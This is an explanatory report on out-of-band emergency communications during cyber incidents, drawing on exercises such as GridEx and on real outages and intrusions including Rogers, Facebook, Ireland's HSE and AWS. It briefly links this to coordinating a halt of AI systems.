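# Out-of-band emergency communications: what cyber exercises keep finding, and what it means for coordinating an AI halt

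## What is out-of-band communication, and why does a cyber crisis need it?

Out-of-band communication uses a channel that does not depend on the network, accounts or devices affected by an incident. Security teams turn to it when an attack has knocked out their email, chat and phones, or when they suspect that the attacker can monitor them. MITRE ATT&CK's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques and defences, lists secure messaging apps, encrypted phone lines, satellite links and dedicated emergency systems as examples. The subject belongs mainly to cybersecurity and disaster planning, but it also matters for AI governance. An AI halt is a deliberate, coordinated stop of some or all running AI systems in an emergency. During one, companies and governments would have to reach one another fast, possibly over tools that themselves run on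 AI.

In this invented example, a freight company uses single sign-on, so one login opens every application its employees use. Late one evening, a security analyst notices that someone has used an administrator's account to create several new users. She has found an intruder who controls the login system. The company keeps its response plan and the list of people to call in the same folder on an internal file site. Under the plan, she should open an incident room in the company chat and start a video meeting. She and everyone she wants to wake up need the login for all of this. The intruder can lock them out, or leave everything running and read what they write.

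Although the company is fictional, real attackers behave this way. *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory from the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), updated with foreign partners in July 2025, describes a criminal group that searches a victim's Slack, Microsoft Teams and Exchange email for discussion of the intrusion. Members frequently join the calls on which the victim's staff plan their response, sometimes under identities they have created inside the victim's systems. In earlier intrusions, they also connected their own login service to the victim's single sign-on, which let them sign in as anyone, even after password changes. The agencies do not list this tactic as current.

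The freight company's staff use email, chat and video meetings every day, so these are its primary channels. For most organisations, mobile phones are also a primary channel. A fallback channel is one that an organisation keeps for times when it cannot use or cannot trust the primary one. Suppose the freight company has bought a second chat product as a fallback, from another vendor and running in another data centre. Staff sign in to it with the company login, so the intruder can open it as easily as the first. The login is a shared dependency, something both channels need, so if it fails, both channels fail. A fallback channel is out-of-band only if it is independent of whatever has failed.

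Companies can easily end up with arrangements like this. IT Brew's *An action plan when a cyberattack takes down comms* (2023) explains that companies can tie Office 365 to Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of user accounts, and that an attacker with the directory's administrator credentials may then be able to read both email and internal chat. Recovery can also depend on the system that has failed. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, advises organisations to keep written procedures for tasks they may need urgently, such as redeploying the main login platform. If opening those instructions requires logging in through that platform, nobody can read them while it is down.

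Whether a device is out-of-band therefore depends on which systems are under attack. An employee's personal mobile, dialled from a printed list, is out-of-band if the login system has been compromised, but not if the attack is on the mobile network. Even in the freight company's case the phone may not be secure, because Scattered Spider has also persuaded phone carriers to move a victim's number to a SIM card the group controls.

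### Loss and compromise

The intruder could cause two different failures at the freight company. A channel is lost when it stops carrying messages, and compromised when it still carries them but an adversary can read, alter or forge them. According to the US government's catalogue of security controls, in the passage that the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces, damage to the ordinary channel's confidentiality (who can read a message), integrity (whether it is genuine) or availability should leave the out-of-band channel untouched. Loss affects availability, while compromise affects confidentiality or integrity.

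Industrial systems show the difference clearly. MITRE ATT&CK's *Out-of-Band Communications Channel* (2019), the sister entry for systems such as factories and power grids, covers an attacker who blocks commands to remote equipment. The remedy is to radio a technician on site, who does the job by hand. The entry also covers an attacker who falsifies the readings on operators' screens, in which case the operators use a second channel to check them.

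After a loss of communications, people can use almost any channel that gets through, even an open radio frequency that strangers can hear. After a compromise, they need secrecy and proof of identity, and a channel that gets through may provide neither. For example, the freight company's help desk might get a call at midnight from a man who gives the name of the head of security and wants a password reset. The help desk may hear him clearly but cannot tell who he is without a check, such as calling back a number kept on paper or asking for a phrase agreed in advance. Scattered Spider makes calls like this, posing as employees. For secrecy without advanced equipment, Sledjeski and Bristow (2025), in *Building PACE Capabilities for the Current Threat Environment*, a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, suggest codebooks that people share beforehand so that they can talk over an open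 channel without giving much away.

The two failures also call for opposite ways of changing channel. After a loss, the company wants everyone to hear about the move, but after a compromise, a notice in the old chat would show the intruder where everyone is going. A joint advisory that CISA (2020) announced with partner agencies abroad warns against tipping off an intruder too early, because the intruder may change tactics. According to HSToday, the advisory lists discussing the response over the network under investigation as a common mistake, and an alerted intruder may hide the traces or do more damage, for instance by setting off ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment).

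One intrusion can cause both failures. A ransomware group may read its victim's email for days and then encrypt the email servers. A company that has prepared only for the outage will have used email to plan its defence during those days, and the intruder could have read the plans.

### Who has to reach whom

Incident response was once mostly the work of an organisation's own specialists. Nelson and colleagues now describe a much larger group, inside and outside the organisation and sometimes spread around the world: leaders, lawyers, press officers, system owners, hired responders, and cloud and internet providers. CISA's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), published in September with the FBI and four allied agencies, adds the people who need to hear from a service provider during an outage, from operators of critical infrastructure to the general public. The group is wider still in a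 national emergency, and CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* (2024) covers federal agencies, private companies, state, local, tribal and territorial governments, and international partners.

The table lists the main links. Its right-hand column is inferred from what each link carries, and a particular incident could reverse any entry in it.

| Link | What it carries | The more dangerous failure |
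|---|---|---|
| Technical staff with one another and with hired responders | Evidence, log files, suspect accounts, the moment chosen to cut the intruder off | Compromise: the intruder learns the plan |
| Technical staff and executives | Facts in one direction; in the other, decisions such as shutting down or rebuilding a critical service | Both: delay, or a forged order |
| The company and its suppliers | Requests to switch off a service; a supplier's warning that it has seen the same attack elsewhere | Compromise: an impostor at either end |
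| The company and other firms that rely on it | Effects on operations and protective steps to take | Loss: the damage spreads while they wait |
| The company and government | Reports required by law, evidence for the police, agreement before anyone names a culprit publicly | Both |
| The company and its staff, customers and the public | What has failed, whom it affects, what to do | Loss, or a forged announcement |

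During an attack, a company may need to talk to a supplier but have reason to doubt what it hears. A cloud or security provider may spot an attack before any one customer does, because it can compare events across all of them. But Nelson and colleagues point out that such providers often have privileged access to their customers' systems, so a customer has to consider that the intruder may have come in through the provider.

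The links also require different levels of openness at the same time. CISA wants service providers to be open about ordinary outages and to publish frequent updates, but during an active attack too much detail can jeopardise the investigation. A company may have to speak freely to customers and guardedly among its own engineers before it knows whether it is dealing with an outage or an attack.

A phone alone is not enough as a fallback. Hudak (2022), in *To OOB, or Not to OOB?*, written for the security consultancy TrustedSec, says an out-of-band set-up should provide email, voice, real-time messages, file storage and one-way notices to employees, clients and the public, without using any of the organisation's normal infrastructure. Responders also need to know whom to contact, and a printed list would have solved the first problem the freight company's analyst faced that night. The US laboratory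 PNNL advises organisations to list their essential contacts across sectors, including telecom firms and fuel suppliers, and to print the list regularly.

### The four levels of a PACE plan

Many organisations arrange their channels in a PACE plan, which lists primary, alternate, contingency and emergency channels in the order people should use them. The method began in the US military, according to the State of Indiana's *Communications PACE Planning*. The Department of Energy's *2026 Resilient Communications Drill*, a guide for organisations that practise using their fallback channels, describes the levels roughly as follows, except that the example at the last level comes from CISA.

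- Primary: the normal daily method. Example: a meeting on the company's video platform.
- Alternate: another common method, but a less convenient one. Example: text messages between mobile phones.
- Contingency: a method that people rarely use, completely separate from the primary and alternate ones. Example: a satellite phone.
- Emergency: the last resort, slow or limited. Example: a runner who carries a written message.

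No label is tied to a particular technology. The Department of Energy accepts that one organisation may use satellite phones as its alternate channel and text messages as its emergency channel. It also prefers a plan with two or three levels that staff can operate to one with four that they cannot.

A plan can list four channels that all depend on the same device, network or login. CISA's *Leveraging the PACE Plan into the Emergency Communications Ecosystem* (2023) gives the example of a plan that names email, Facebook and texting as three levels, although all three use the same phone and the same cellular data. CISA considers such a list worthless. If the freight company filled its four levels with chat, email, video and its second chat product, one stolen login would open them all. Sledjeski and Bristow apply the same reasoning to telephone companies. They accept a second provider as the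 alternate channel, but they want the contingency channel to survive a system-wide outage because competing providers may share equipment or routes.

Each step down the list makes communication harder. Without email, people can't send attachments and have to read information aloud. With runners, someone has to write out the message and have it carried, and a question about an unclear sentence takes another round trip. CISA therefore expects messages at the lower levels to be shorter and more formal, and recommends set forms so that the sender includes everything the first time.

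PACE plans handle the loss of a channel better than its compromise. In CISA's guide, users move to the next level once they have confirmed that the current method has failed. But when an intruder is secretly reading a channel, every message still arrives, so a company that waits for a breakdown will keep using it. Sledjeski and Bristow recommend that staff also switch quietly to an out-of-band channel when they suspect intruders in the network, or when an event named in advance occurs, such as a geopolitical crisis.

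### How exercises produce findings

Much of the evidence on whether fallbacks work comes from exercises. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss what they would do but don't operate real systems. Much of Sledjeski and Bristow's material comes from a tabletop that MITRE ran in 2024 with more than 200 participants from 70 organisations. In a functional exercise, participants carry out their response procedures against simulated events. Participants in a tabletop can discover that two agencies each expect the other to call first, but they can't discover that a backup radio has a flat battery, as they might in a functional exercise.

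A drill is narrower and covers a single task. The Department of Energy's drill ran through September 2026. Each organisation picked its own date, and the Department suggested trying at least two alternate two-way systems and using them to share information with at least two other offices. Players normally knew the time and had briefed the people they would call, so a successful call is weak evidence that an unannounced one at three in the morning would work. For a harder test, organisations could run the drill without notice or pretend that internet access was down.

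Organisers steer most exercises with injects, which are scripted events or messages given to the players as the exercise unfolds. In Security Magazine, a consultant who runs tabletops for clients describes an inject that takes away email, Teams and the company's status page, leaving the players to coordinate the response and inform their customers without them. In this consultant's experience, most organisations' response breaks down at that point, though this is one practitioner's impression. Such an exercise can show how players cope without their usual channels, but it cannot show how often real attacks disable them, because the organiser scripted the loss.

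After an exercise, the organisers usually write an after-action report on what it showed and what should change. The people who designed the scenario therefore also decide which difficulties to record, and they may publish only part of the report or none of it. In the Department of Energy's drill, each organisation debriefs itself and assigns its own corrective actions. The Department collects a voluntary feedback form, keeps the answers confidential and uses them only to track participation. So if a satellite phone failed to connect in September, the public probably won't learn of it from the drill.

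## What have the large cyber exercises found about communications?

The clearest findings about lost communications come from GridEx, a security exercise for the North American power grid. The industry's threat-sharing centre, E-ISAC, runs it every two years. E-ISAC is part of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit. The *Grid Security Exercise GridEx II After-Action Report* (NERC, 2014) gives NERC's mission as ensuring the reliability of the bulk power system, meaning the large power stations and high-voltage lines that supply local networks.

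GridEx has two parts. In "distributed play", utilities and other organisations take part from their own workplaces and respond to scripted events, called injects. NERC supplies a baseline scenario, which each organisation can adapt to its own equipment and plans. In the executive tabletop, senior people from industry and government discuss the decisions they would face in such an attack. The best-known communications findings come from the tabletop, so they are based on discussion rather than on trying to restart a power station without phones.

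### GridEx, from 2013 to 2025

GridEx grew from 234 organisations at GridEx II in 2013 to 364 at GridEx III in 2015 and 450 at GridEx IV in 2017, but a larger exercise did not necessarily test communications well. NERC's *Grid Security Exercise GridEx IV Lessons Learned* (2018) reports that 22% of respondents said the exercise had given them no effective chance to practise their external communications plans. Even if the exercise went smoothly, it gave little evidence that these respondents could reach people outside their own organisations in a crisis.

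By GridEx V, in 2019, NERC was urging the power industry to coordinate with the telephone and data companies it depends on. That could help a telephone company decide which sites to repair first and help a utility decide which telephone exchanges need electricity soonest, but it would not give either of them another way to talk while the network was down.

GridEx VI, which involved 293 organisations in November 2021, simulated the loss of both landline and mobile service. According to the report that Utility Dive quotes, participants agreed that losing communications would "essentially halt the grid restoration process".

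After a wide blackout, operators cannot switch the whole grid back on at once. They start a few power stations that can run without an outside supply, energise lines outwards from them, and add customers in small blocks so that supply and demand stay matched. Engineers at the power stations and substations have to agree on the order of these steps. If they have also lost their remote readings, a call may be the only way to learn the state of each other's equipment.

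The phone network also needs the grid. Brandon Wales, then CISA's executive director, told Utility Dive that communications companies cannot operate effectively without power, and that power companies cannot restore it without coordinating over communications links. Batteries and generators at telephone sites delay the problem, but if they run down before the local supply returns, each industry has to wait for the other.

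Participants therefore saw an urgent need for simple, highly reliable alternatives for essential grid communications. They were willing to give up features for reliability, which makes sense because an operator who needs to hear "close the breaker now" has little use for video or shared documents.

Utilities already had satellite phones and mobile radios, and Wales said that the report "is not implying that there are no backups". California ISO runs a grid and is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, overseeing grid stability across that region. *Emergency Communication Tools*, a presentation that California ISO (2021) gave in September 2021, two months before the exercise, lists the channels it had to consider, which were the mobile network, the old telephone service, satellites in high and low orbits, ultra-high-frequency radio and high-frequency radio.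 California ISO also had a second site at Lincoln to back up its headquarters in Folsom.

But a coordinator can own all of that equipment and still be unable to reach a small utility that has only mobile phones. The GridEx VI finding is best read as applying to all the organisations that must act together. On that reading, Wales's caveat is compatible with the participants' alarm.

GridEx VII, held in November 2023, drew 252 organisations, and about 230 people attended the executive tabletop. Its findings were more specific, and two gaps stood out.

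- The hotline that reliability coordinators use to reach one another had no alternate or diverse channel. A second conference number on the same telephone network would be an alternate channel but not a diverse one.
- Industry leaders had no shared directory of satellite phone numbers. An executive could have a charged phone and a clear view of the sky and still not know what to dial.

The second gap repeats the problem of the printed contact list, this time among the leaders of an entire industry. It is much cheaper to close than the problem GridEx VI raised, since the phones already exist. According to Daily Energy Insider's *GridEx VII's security exercise shows need for industry and government to talk*, the recommendations from the tabletop included options for maintaining voice and data communications. Others dealt with energy markets during long disruptions and with coordination between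 industry and federal governments. A spare channel would not solve these last two problems.

E-ISAC held GridEx VIII in November 2025 with over 370 organisations, nearly 50% more than in 2023. Organisers told SecurityWeek (2025) that participation by small and medium-sized utilities had risen by 70%. *GridEx VIII* (Graham, 2025), written by the head of security at a power cooperative, describes one of the new ways to take part, a short version for small utilities. Wider participation matters for communications because a restoration plan has to reach small utilities as well as those with a radio room.

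The GridEx VIII scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). NERC released its report on 2 March 2026 (American Public Power Association, 2026). Utility Dive's coverage (2026) focused on drones and grid owners' concern about whether they can protect equipment from them.

NERC recommended that reliability coordinators and the Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council, through which power company executives deal with the government, improve the communication processes between them. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* (2026) reproduces this recommendation and another, that defence installations and their industry partners develop a shared understanding of what electricity the installations need.

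Both recommendations are about who tells what to whom, not whether the coordinators' hotline has a second route. The 2025 recommendation on processes therefore doesn't show whether the industry has closed the gap found two years earlier.

The findings from GridEx VI and VII are also much more about losing communications than about having them compromised. A satellite backup for the hotline would not help a coordinator verify that an order to disconnect part of a city was genuine.

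### Do other exercises agree?

The Department of Homeland Security first ran Cyber Storm, the main US national cyber exercise, in February 2006. Its findings covered coordination between agencies, contingency planning and public messaging. The second exercise, in March 2008, came closer to the GridEx result. The Department's final report listed the importance of reliable and tested crisis communication tools among its findings. This supports practising with the tools before a crisis, but it doesn't show that an attack on the players' own network would leave them unable to respond.

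The recent editions of Cyber Storm give less direct support. More than 2,000 people took part in Cyber Storm VIII in March 2022. According to CISA's *Cyber Storm VIII After-Action Report* (2022), the exercise let them practise their response plans and look for ways to coordinate and share information during a large attack on critical infrastructure. The headline findings of that edition and of Cyber Storm IX, in 2024, concern response plans, incident reporting and information sharing, not fallback channels.

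These problems are easy to confuse because in each one somebody doesn't get a message. A water company might find malicious software and tell nobody for two days because its lawyers are unsure whether it must report it. Its email still works, so a satellite phone would not make the warning arrive any sooner. If the same company wants to report the attack at once but has lost its email and has no phone number for the agency, the problem is that it depends on the attacked channel. Cyber Storm's recent headline findings are evidence of the first kind of failure, and counting them towards the second would make the evidence for it look broader than it is.

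The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began its Cyber Europe series in November 2010 with a scenario in which internet connections between countries gradually failed. One of the main results was that about 55% of the countries were not confident they could quickly identify the right person to call in a real crisis, even with the directories they had. GridEx VII found a similar problem 13 years later, in another industry and on another continent, but there the directory was missing.

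In Waking Shark II, a British exercise in November 2013, financial firms and authorities worked through a simulated attack on the wholesale markets. The firms' problem was closer to the one in Cyber Storm, in that they needed someone to collect and pass on a shared account of events. The Bank of England's report the following year recommended that a single industry body coordinate communications across the sector. That body would itself need a channel that survived the attack.

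Two other exercises come closer to simulating a real compromise. One is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn organises each year. Teams defend working computer networks against a team of attackers, so an intruder may be inside the systems the players are using. But team members who sit together can talk in person, so a team may defend its network well without ever needing a remote fallback. A company would need that fallback if its engineers were asleep in different cities.

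Germany's LÜKEX 23 exercise, held in September 2023, simulated a cyberattack on the work of government. The scenario resembles that of an organisation that must manage a crisis using the offices and systems under attack. But the attack was scripted, so the scenario by itself cannot confirm the GridEx finding.

The exercises therefore provide strong evidence about grid restoration but weaker evidence about emergency communications in general. The people who would have to restore the North American grid agree that they could not do it without communications, and they have identified specific links that have no backup. Other exercise series mostly add evidence of unclear contacts and slow reporting. Exercises would test the harder part of the problem if players discovered that an adversary was reading their fallback channel and had to switch to another without alerting the adversary.

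The table compares the exercises discussed above that have a communications finding. "Unclear" marks a point that the finding does not settle.

| Exercise | Year | Channels lost or compromised? | Did players have to switch channel? | Communications finding | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Storm II | 2008 | Unclear | Unclear | Crisis communication tools need to be reliable and tested | Readiness of tools |
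| Cyber Europe | 2010 | Loss of internet links between countries | Unclear | 55% of countries doubted they could quickly find the right contact | Contacts |
| Waking Shark II | 2013 | Unclear | Unclear | The financial sector needs one body to coordinate communications | Information sharing |
| GridEx IV | 2017 | Unclear | Unclear | 22% had no effective chance to practise external communications plans | Limited test |
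| GridEx V | 2019 | Unclear | Unclear | The power industry should coordinate with communications providers | Dependence on providers |
| GridEx VI | 2021 | Loss of landline and mobile service | Not at the tabletop, which was a discussion | Loss of communications would essentially halt restoration | Dependence on a lost channel |
| Cyber Storm VIII | 2022 | Unclear | Unclear | Headline findings on plans, reporting and information sharing | Information sharing |
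| GridEx VII | 2023 | The gaps concern loss | Not at the tabletop, which was a discussion | No alternate or diverse channel for the coordinators' hotline; no shared satellite phone directory | Missing fallback and contacts |
| Cyber Storm IX | 2024 | Unclear | Unclear | Headline findings on plans, reporting and information sharing | Information sharing |
| GridEx VIII | 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Reliability coordinators and the industry council should improve their communication processes | Coordination |

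## Do real attacks and outages show the same dependence?

Real failures are a better test than scripted ones of whether responders depend on the networks they are trying to repair. Several organisations have published accounts of their own failures or opened their records to outside investigators. In the four large failures described first, responders lost tools they needed to talk to one another or to reach the faulty equipment. It is harder to tell how much this delayed them, because they also had other problems.

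### Rogers loses its own phones

Rogers is one of Canada's largest telephone and internet companies. At 4:43 a.m. on 8 July 2022, its staff deleted a filter from some of its routers, the machines that direct data through a network. The filter had limited how many routes those machines passed to the routers at the core. Without it, the core routers received more routes than their memory could hold, and within 15 minutes they crashed. Rogers ran its mobile and fixed-line services over the same core, so more than 12 million customers lost mobile, home phone and internet service, most of them for about a day.

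According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian telecom regulator, the outage made it hard for Rogers staff to reach one another because they relied on the company's own mobile and internet service, and few had SIM cards from other carriers. Engineers also lost the management network they normally used to inspect distant equipment, because it ran over the failed core. The crisis plan called for a fully staffed "war room", but Rogers struggled to summon the people meant to staff it.

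Rogers improvised by getting SIM cards from other operators and having people carry them to remote sites, but the cards didn't go out until nearly five hours after the fault. Technicians also had to travel to the failed routers. Rogers took about 14 hours to find the cause, and Xona Partners concluded that the shortage of other ways to communicate had slowed the response.

That shortage explains only part of the 14 hours. Engineers could not at first read the error logs on the failed routers. Rogers had also made several changes to the network that night, and the engineers first investigated the wrong routers. Working phones would have let them assemble sooner but would not have given them remote access to the logs.

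The warnings that Rogers sent to outsiders give a clearer view of the communications problem.

| Time after the fault | Whom Rogers contacted |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 17 minutes | Senior technology executives at two rivals, Bell and TELUS |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | The companies that run Canada's 911 networks |
| 4 hours 11 minutes | Customers, through Twitter |
| 6 hours 36 minutes | The regulator, and the company that distributes public emergency alerts |

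Rogers argued that it could not have warned the 911 network companies earlier because its operations centre had no connection. But Bell and TELUS are two of those companies, and Rogers's chief technology officer had reached his counterparts at both more than two and a half hours before the formal warning. He told them about the outage and cautioned them about possible cyberattacks. Xona Partners pointed out that the warning did not have to come from the operations centre, and judged that Rogers either had no proper plan for contacting these companies or had not followed it. More SIM cards would not have fixed that planning failure. For comparison, US rules adopted later that year give phone companies at most 30 minutes to warn 911 centres after discovering such an outage.

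Rogers's radio masts kept transmitting while the core was down, so many phones stayed connected to a network that could not carry 911 calls instead of switching to a rival's. Some customers could have got through by taking out their SIM card, but Rogers did not tell them so. People have little reason to try something else when their phone shows a signal. Similarly, a responder who plans to change channel when the first one goes dead could stay on a channel that appears to work but cannot carry messages.

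Rogers has since given everyone on its crisis teams a backup service from another company. It has also built a separate management network.

### Facebook's emergency route fails too

Facebook had an out-of-band route into its equipment but lost it in an outage on 4 October 2021. During routine maintenance, an engineer issued a command meant to measure spare capacity on the links between the company's data centres, but it took down all of those links. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug.

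Facebook's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into numerical addresses, could no longer reach the data centres. The servers were programmed to treat this as a sign of a bad connection and to stop advertising themselves to the internet. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were unreachable for about six hours.

Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, explained the next day that the loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools engineers would have used to investigate. Both the normal and the out-of-band routes into the network were down. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres, where the physical security protecting the buildings and machines slowed them down. The Verge reported that employees who were already signed in to Zoom or Google Docs could keep using them as a fallback, but anyone who needed to sign in with a work account could not.

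Janardhan credited earlier drills with helping staff to bring services back without overloading them. But those drills had never simulated the loss of all the links between data centres, and they left Facebook unprepared for the difficulty of getting into them.

### Ireland's health service switches off its own channels

The Rogers and Facebook failures were accidents, whereas in Ireland the responders cut some of their own channels to contain an attack. On 14 May 2021, criminals set off the Conti ransomware in the network of the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health system. The HSE shut down all its IT systems nationwide, which cut off email and networked phone lines. Staff turned to mobile phones, older analogue lines and meetings in person.

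The HSE had more than 130,000 staff at 4,000 locations. The attack affected more than 80% of its IT, according to the news site The Stack's summary of PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), the independent review that the HSE's board requested. Of 54 acute hospitals, 31 cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy. The HSE's only written plan for recovering from ransomware on this scale covered Active Directory.

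According to figures in *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, the HSE detected the intrusion after 57 days, against an average of 207 for such attacks, but then took 130 days to restore service, against an average of 70. A brief by the US health department, HHS, also gives four months for full recovery.

Lost communications cannot account for most of this harm. A hospital that has lost its scans and patient records will cancel a radiotherapy session even if every phone in the building works. The case does support having a fallback ready from the first hour, because responders may have to switch off their own email and phones before they know how far an intruder has got, even if the attacker has not touched those channels.

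### One cloud region takes down several fallbacks

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing to other companies, many of which sell communication tools. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, its customers in Northern Virginia lost access to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. The database still worked, but its DNS records no longer contained any addresses for it. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two copies of the program that updates those records had interfered with each other. One had fallen far behind and overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one. The other then deleted the old set because it was out of date.

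Engineers restored the addresses by hand after about two and a half hours. By then other systems had built up backlogs that overwhelmed them in turn, so the disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours. It reached much of what a company might use to manage a crisis:

- Slack. Slack (2025) reported trouble with sending messages, loading channels, starting audio calls and logging in. Some users also failed to receive the emails that carry a second login code.
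- Zoom. A copy of Zoom's notice in IsDown's *Issue with Zoom Services* (2025) lists Meetings and Chat as degraded for about 15 hours. In the University of York's *Issues with external services* (2025), the university told staff and students who could not open a meeting in the app to try a web browser, and later found that scheduling calls was also affected.
- Signal. The encrypted messenger was down for some people, as its president, Meredith Whittaker, confirmed in a post that Gizmodo's *Signal President Spars With Elon Musk Over Trust in Private Messengers* (2025) reproduces. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) describes a failure lasting hours.
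- Opsgenie, which wakes engineers when something breaks, and Jira and Confluence, where many teams keep tasks and written procedures. FireHydrant's *Service Status Update* (2025), from a competitor, lists all three as unreachable. Their owner, Atlassian (2025), dates the disruption to its products from 06:48 UTC on 20 October to 04:05 the next day, more than 21 hours.
- Amazon Connect, which runs call centres. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence.

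A fault in one AWS region caused trouble for Slack, Zoom and Signal on the same morning. A company could have chosen these as its primary, alternate and contingency channels and seemed well prepared, since they come from three vendors and Signal is a non-profit's encrypted messenger with no commercial tie to the other two. The National (2025) found that many Signal users had not known it relied on AWS.

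Most of these failures were partial. Many people could still send messages, and IsDown's copy of the Zoom notice lists the incident as minor. PagerDuty, another company that alerts engineers to faults, managed its own response on Slack during the outage. The event therefore shows that supposedly separate channels can degrade together, but not that they all stopped working at once.

During a partial failure, people cannot easily tell when to leave a channel or when to return. Slack announced at about 4:25 a.m. that the problem was resolved, but errors continued and it reopened the incident at 9:20. A team that had moved to another tool overnight and came back after the announcement would have had to move again.

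Spreading a service over several regions helps, and a correction that users attached to a US senator's post about the outage, quoted by The National, called reliance on a single AWS region malpractice. But using several regions did not fully protect incident.io, which sells incident-management software and runs its product in several regions of Google's cloud, a competitor of AWS. The company reports in *Service disruption on October 20, 2025* (2025) that it still had trouble with on-call notifications, one kind of single sign-on and its incident note taker, because some of its suppliers used AWS or depended on others that did. A customer would have had to ask about incident.io's own suppliers to discover this beforehand.

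AWS's own support centre was also affected, and for nearly three hours customers could not open, read or update requests for help. The centre had switched to another region as designed, but a separate system that holds account details was sending it incorrect data, which blocked legitimate users. AWS had designed the centre to bypass that system if it failed to respond, but not if it returned incorrect data. AWS engineers also had to repair some of their internal tools, which they did within about an hour and a half, before they could proceed with the recovery.

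The outage is good evidence of shared dependencies but weak evidence of the harm they cause, because none of these companies estimates how much longer its customers took to handle their own emergencies.

### Channels that worked while an intruder listened

Compromise of a communication channel is harder to document than its loss, because nothing stops working and victims have reasons to keep quiet about what an intruder read. The best evidence comes from official warnings and a few company disclosures.

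State hackers targeted incident responders' communications before Scattered Spider began joining its victims' response calls. In the SolarWinds breach of 2020, Russian intelligence got into US agencies and companies through a tampered software update. CISA warned that the intruders had targeted the email accounts of IT and incident-response staff. It advised victims to treat their discussions of the breach as highly sensitive, and to use out-of-band communication to tell staff how to handle those discussions.

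Microsoft reported a similar case in January 2024. A Russian state group known as Midnight Blizzard had been reading a small number of Microsoft corporate email accounts since late November, including those of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft found that the group had first searched for information about itself. For about six weeks, the group may have been able to read anything employees emailed those colleagues about it. Microsoft's disclosure covered the theft and the investigation, but not what its responders used instead of email or whether switching delayed them.

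Intrusions into US telephone companies raised the same concern about the phone network, which many organisations treat as their fallback. In November 2024, the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of these companies. The group, which security researchers call Salt Typhoon, had stolen customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. It had also copied information that police had requested under court orders.

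Phone calls went through normally throughout. In December 2024, CISA told people at high risk, such as senior officials, to assume that others could intercept or alter anything they sent from a mobile device, and to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. Only the sender and recipient hold the keys to these messages, so the phone company carrying them cannot read them.

In a joint advisory in August 2025, US and allied agencies warned that the hackers behind such intrusions often take over mail servers or administrators' accounts to watch for signs that they have been detected. The agencies told organisations to shield their investigations from this monitoring, and to work out the full extent of the intruders' access before removing them. That work might take weeks, during which responders would need a private channel while everyone else kept using the compromised one as if nothing had happened.

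CISA's guidance named Signal as an example of a suitable app. Ten months later, Signal failed for some of its users in the AWS outage. The advice was still sound, because Signal does not hold the keys to its users' messages and, as Gizmodo noted, running on someone else's servers does not necessarily expose them. Encryption does not help deliver messages, however, so an official whose only private channel was Signal had good protection against Salt Typhoon but no backup during the outage.

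### Two later cases from telecoms and the grid

Canada turned part of what Rogers had improvised into a standing arrangement. Two months after the outage, the country's largest carriers signed an emergency roaming agreement that lets customers of a failed network use a competitor's. It also covers help between carriers and communication with the public and the authorities. *Emergency Roaming and Mutual Assistance Reports*, a file kept by the regulator, the CRTC, includes a letter of 22 April 2026 in which TELUS reported that it had used the agreement to request roaming from Rogers, which had needed TELUS in 2022.

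The letter shows that a carrier has now used the procedure, which is some progress on a signed promise. It does not show whether roaming would have worked in July 2022, when phones stayed connected to masts that had no working core network behind them. Xona Partners recommended that Rogers test that situation.

The power industry also keeps recording communication failures that involve no attacker. NERC's *Lessons Learned Posted* (2026) announced a lesson on a telecommunications loss caused by a lack of contractor oversight. A year earlier, PJM (2025), which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, presented another NERC lesson, about operators who lost monitoring and control when communication between two control centres failed. Its recommendations included redundant power and data paths, and operations staff at the backup control centre during routine work.

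That second failure was in data links between machines, so it is not direct evidence that people could not talk. But operators who lose their readings depend more on the phone. People already at their desks in the backup centre can take over without waiting to be called in.

### Where improvised channels were good enough

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, handled a severe ransomware attack better than most. On 19 March 2019, the ransomware spread through its computers worldwide. Staff taped paper signs to office entrances warning colleagues not to connect anything to the network. The company's email ran in Microsoft's cloud, separate from the encrypted machines, so people could still read it on phones and tablets. With its website down, Hydro posted updates on Facebook, and its finance chief held a press conference the same day.

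Hydro estimated that the attack still cost it 300 to 350 million kroner in the first week, then roughly 35 to 40 million dollars. It attributed most of this to lost margins and volumes in the division that makes shaped aluminium products. The company was able to tell employees and customers what was going on even though it could not run all its plants normally.

Hydro was partly lucky. Its everyday email happened to be in the cloud, outside the damage, but Hydro had not set it up as an emergency channel. The arrangement also protected Hydro only against losing its email, not against intruders reading it. The intruders had been inside the network for months, and if they had also gained access to the cloud email, they could have read Hydro's discussions of its recovery that week.

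Other improvised channels also helped. Rogers's technology chief reached his counterparts at two rival companies within 80 minutes. Irish health service staff kept communicating by mobile phone and in person. During the AWS outage, PagerDuty lost its links to conferencing services and some of its cloud monitoring. It relied on self-hosted dashboards, stayed on Slack, and readied other channels in case Slack got worse. PagerDuty's response was closer to preparation than to improvisation, and it put little burden on the company.

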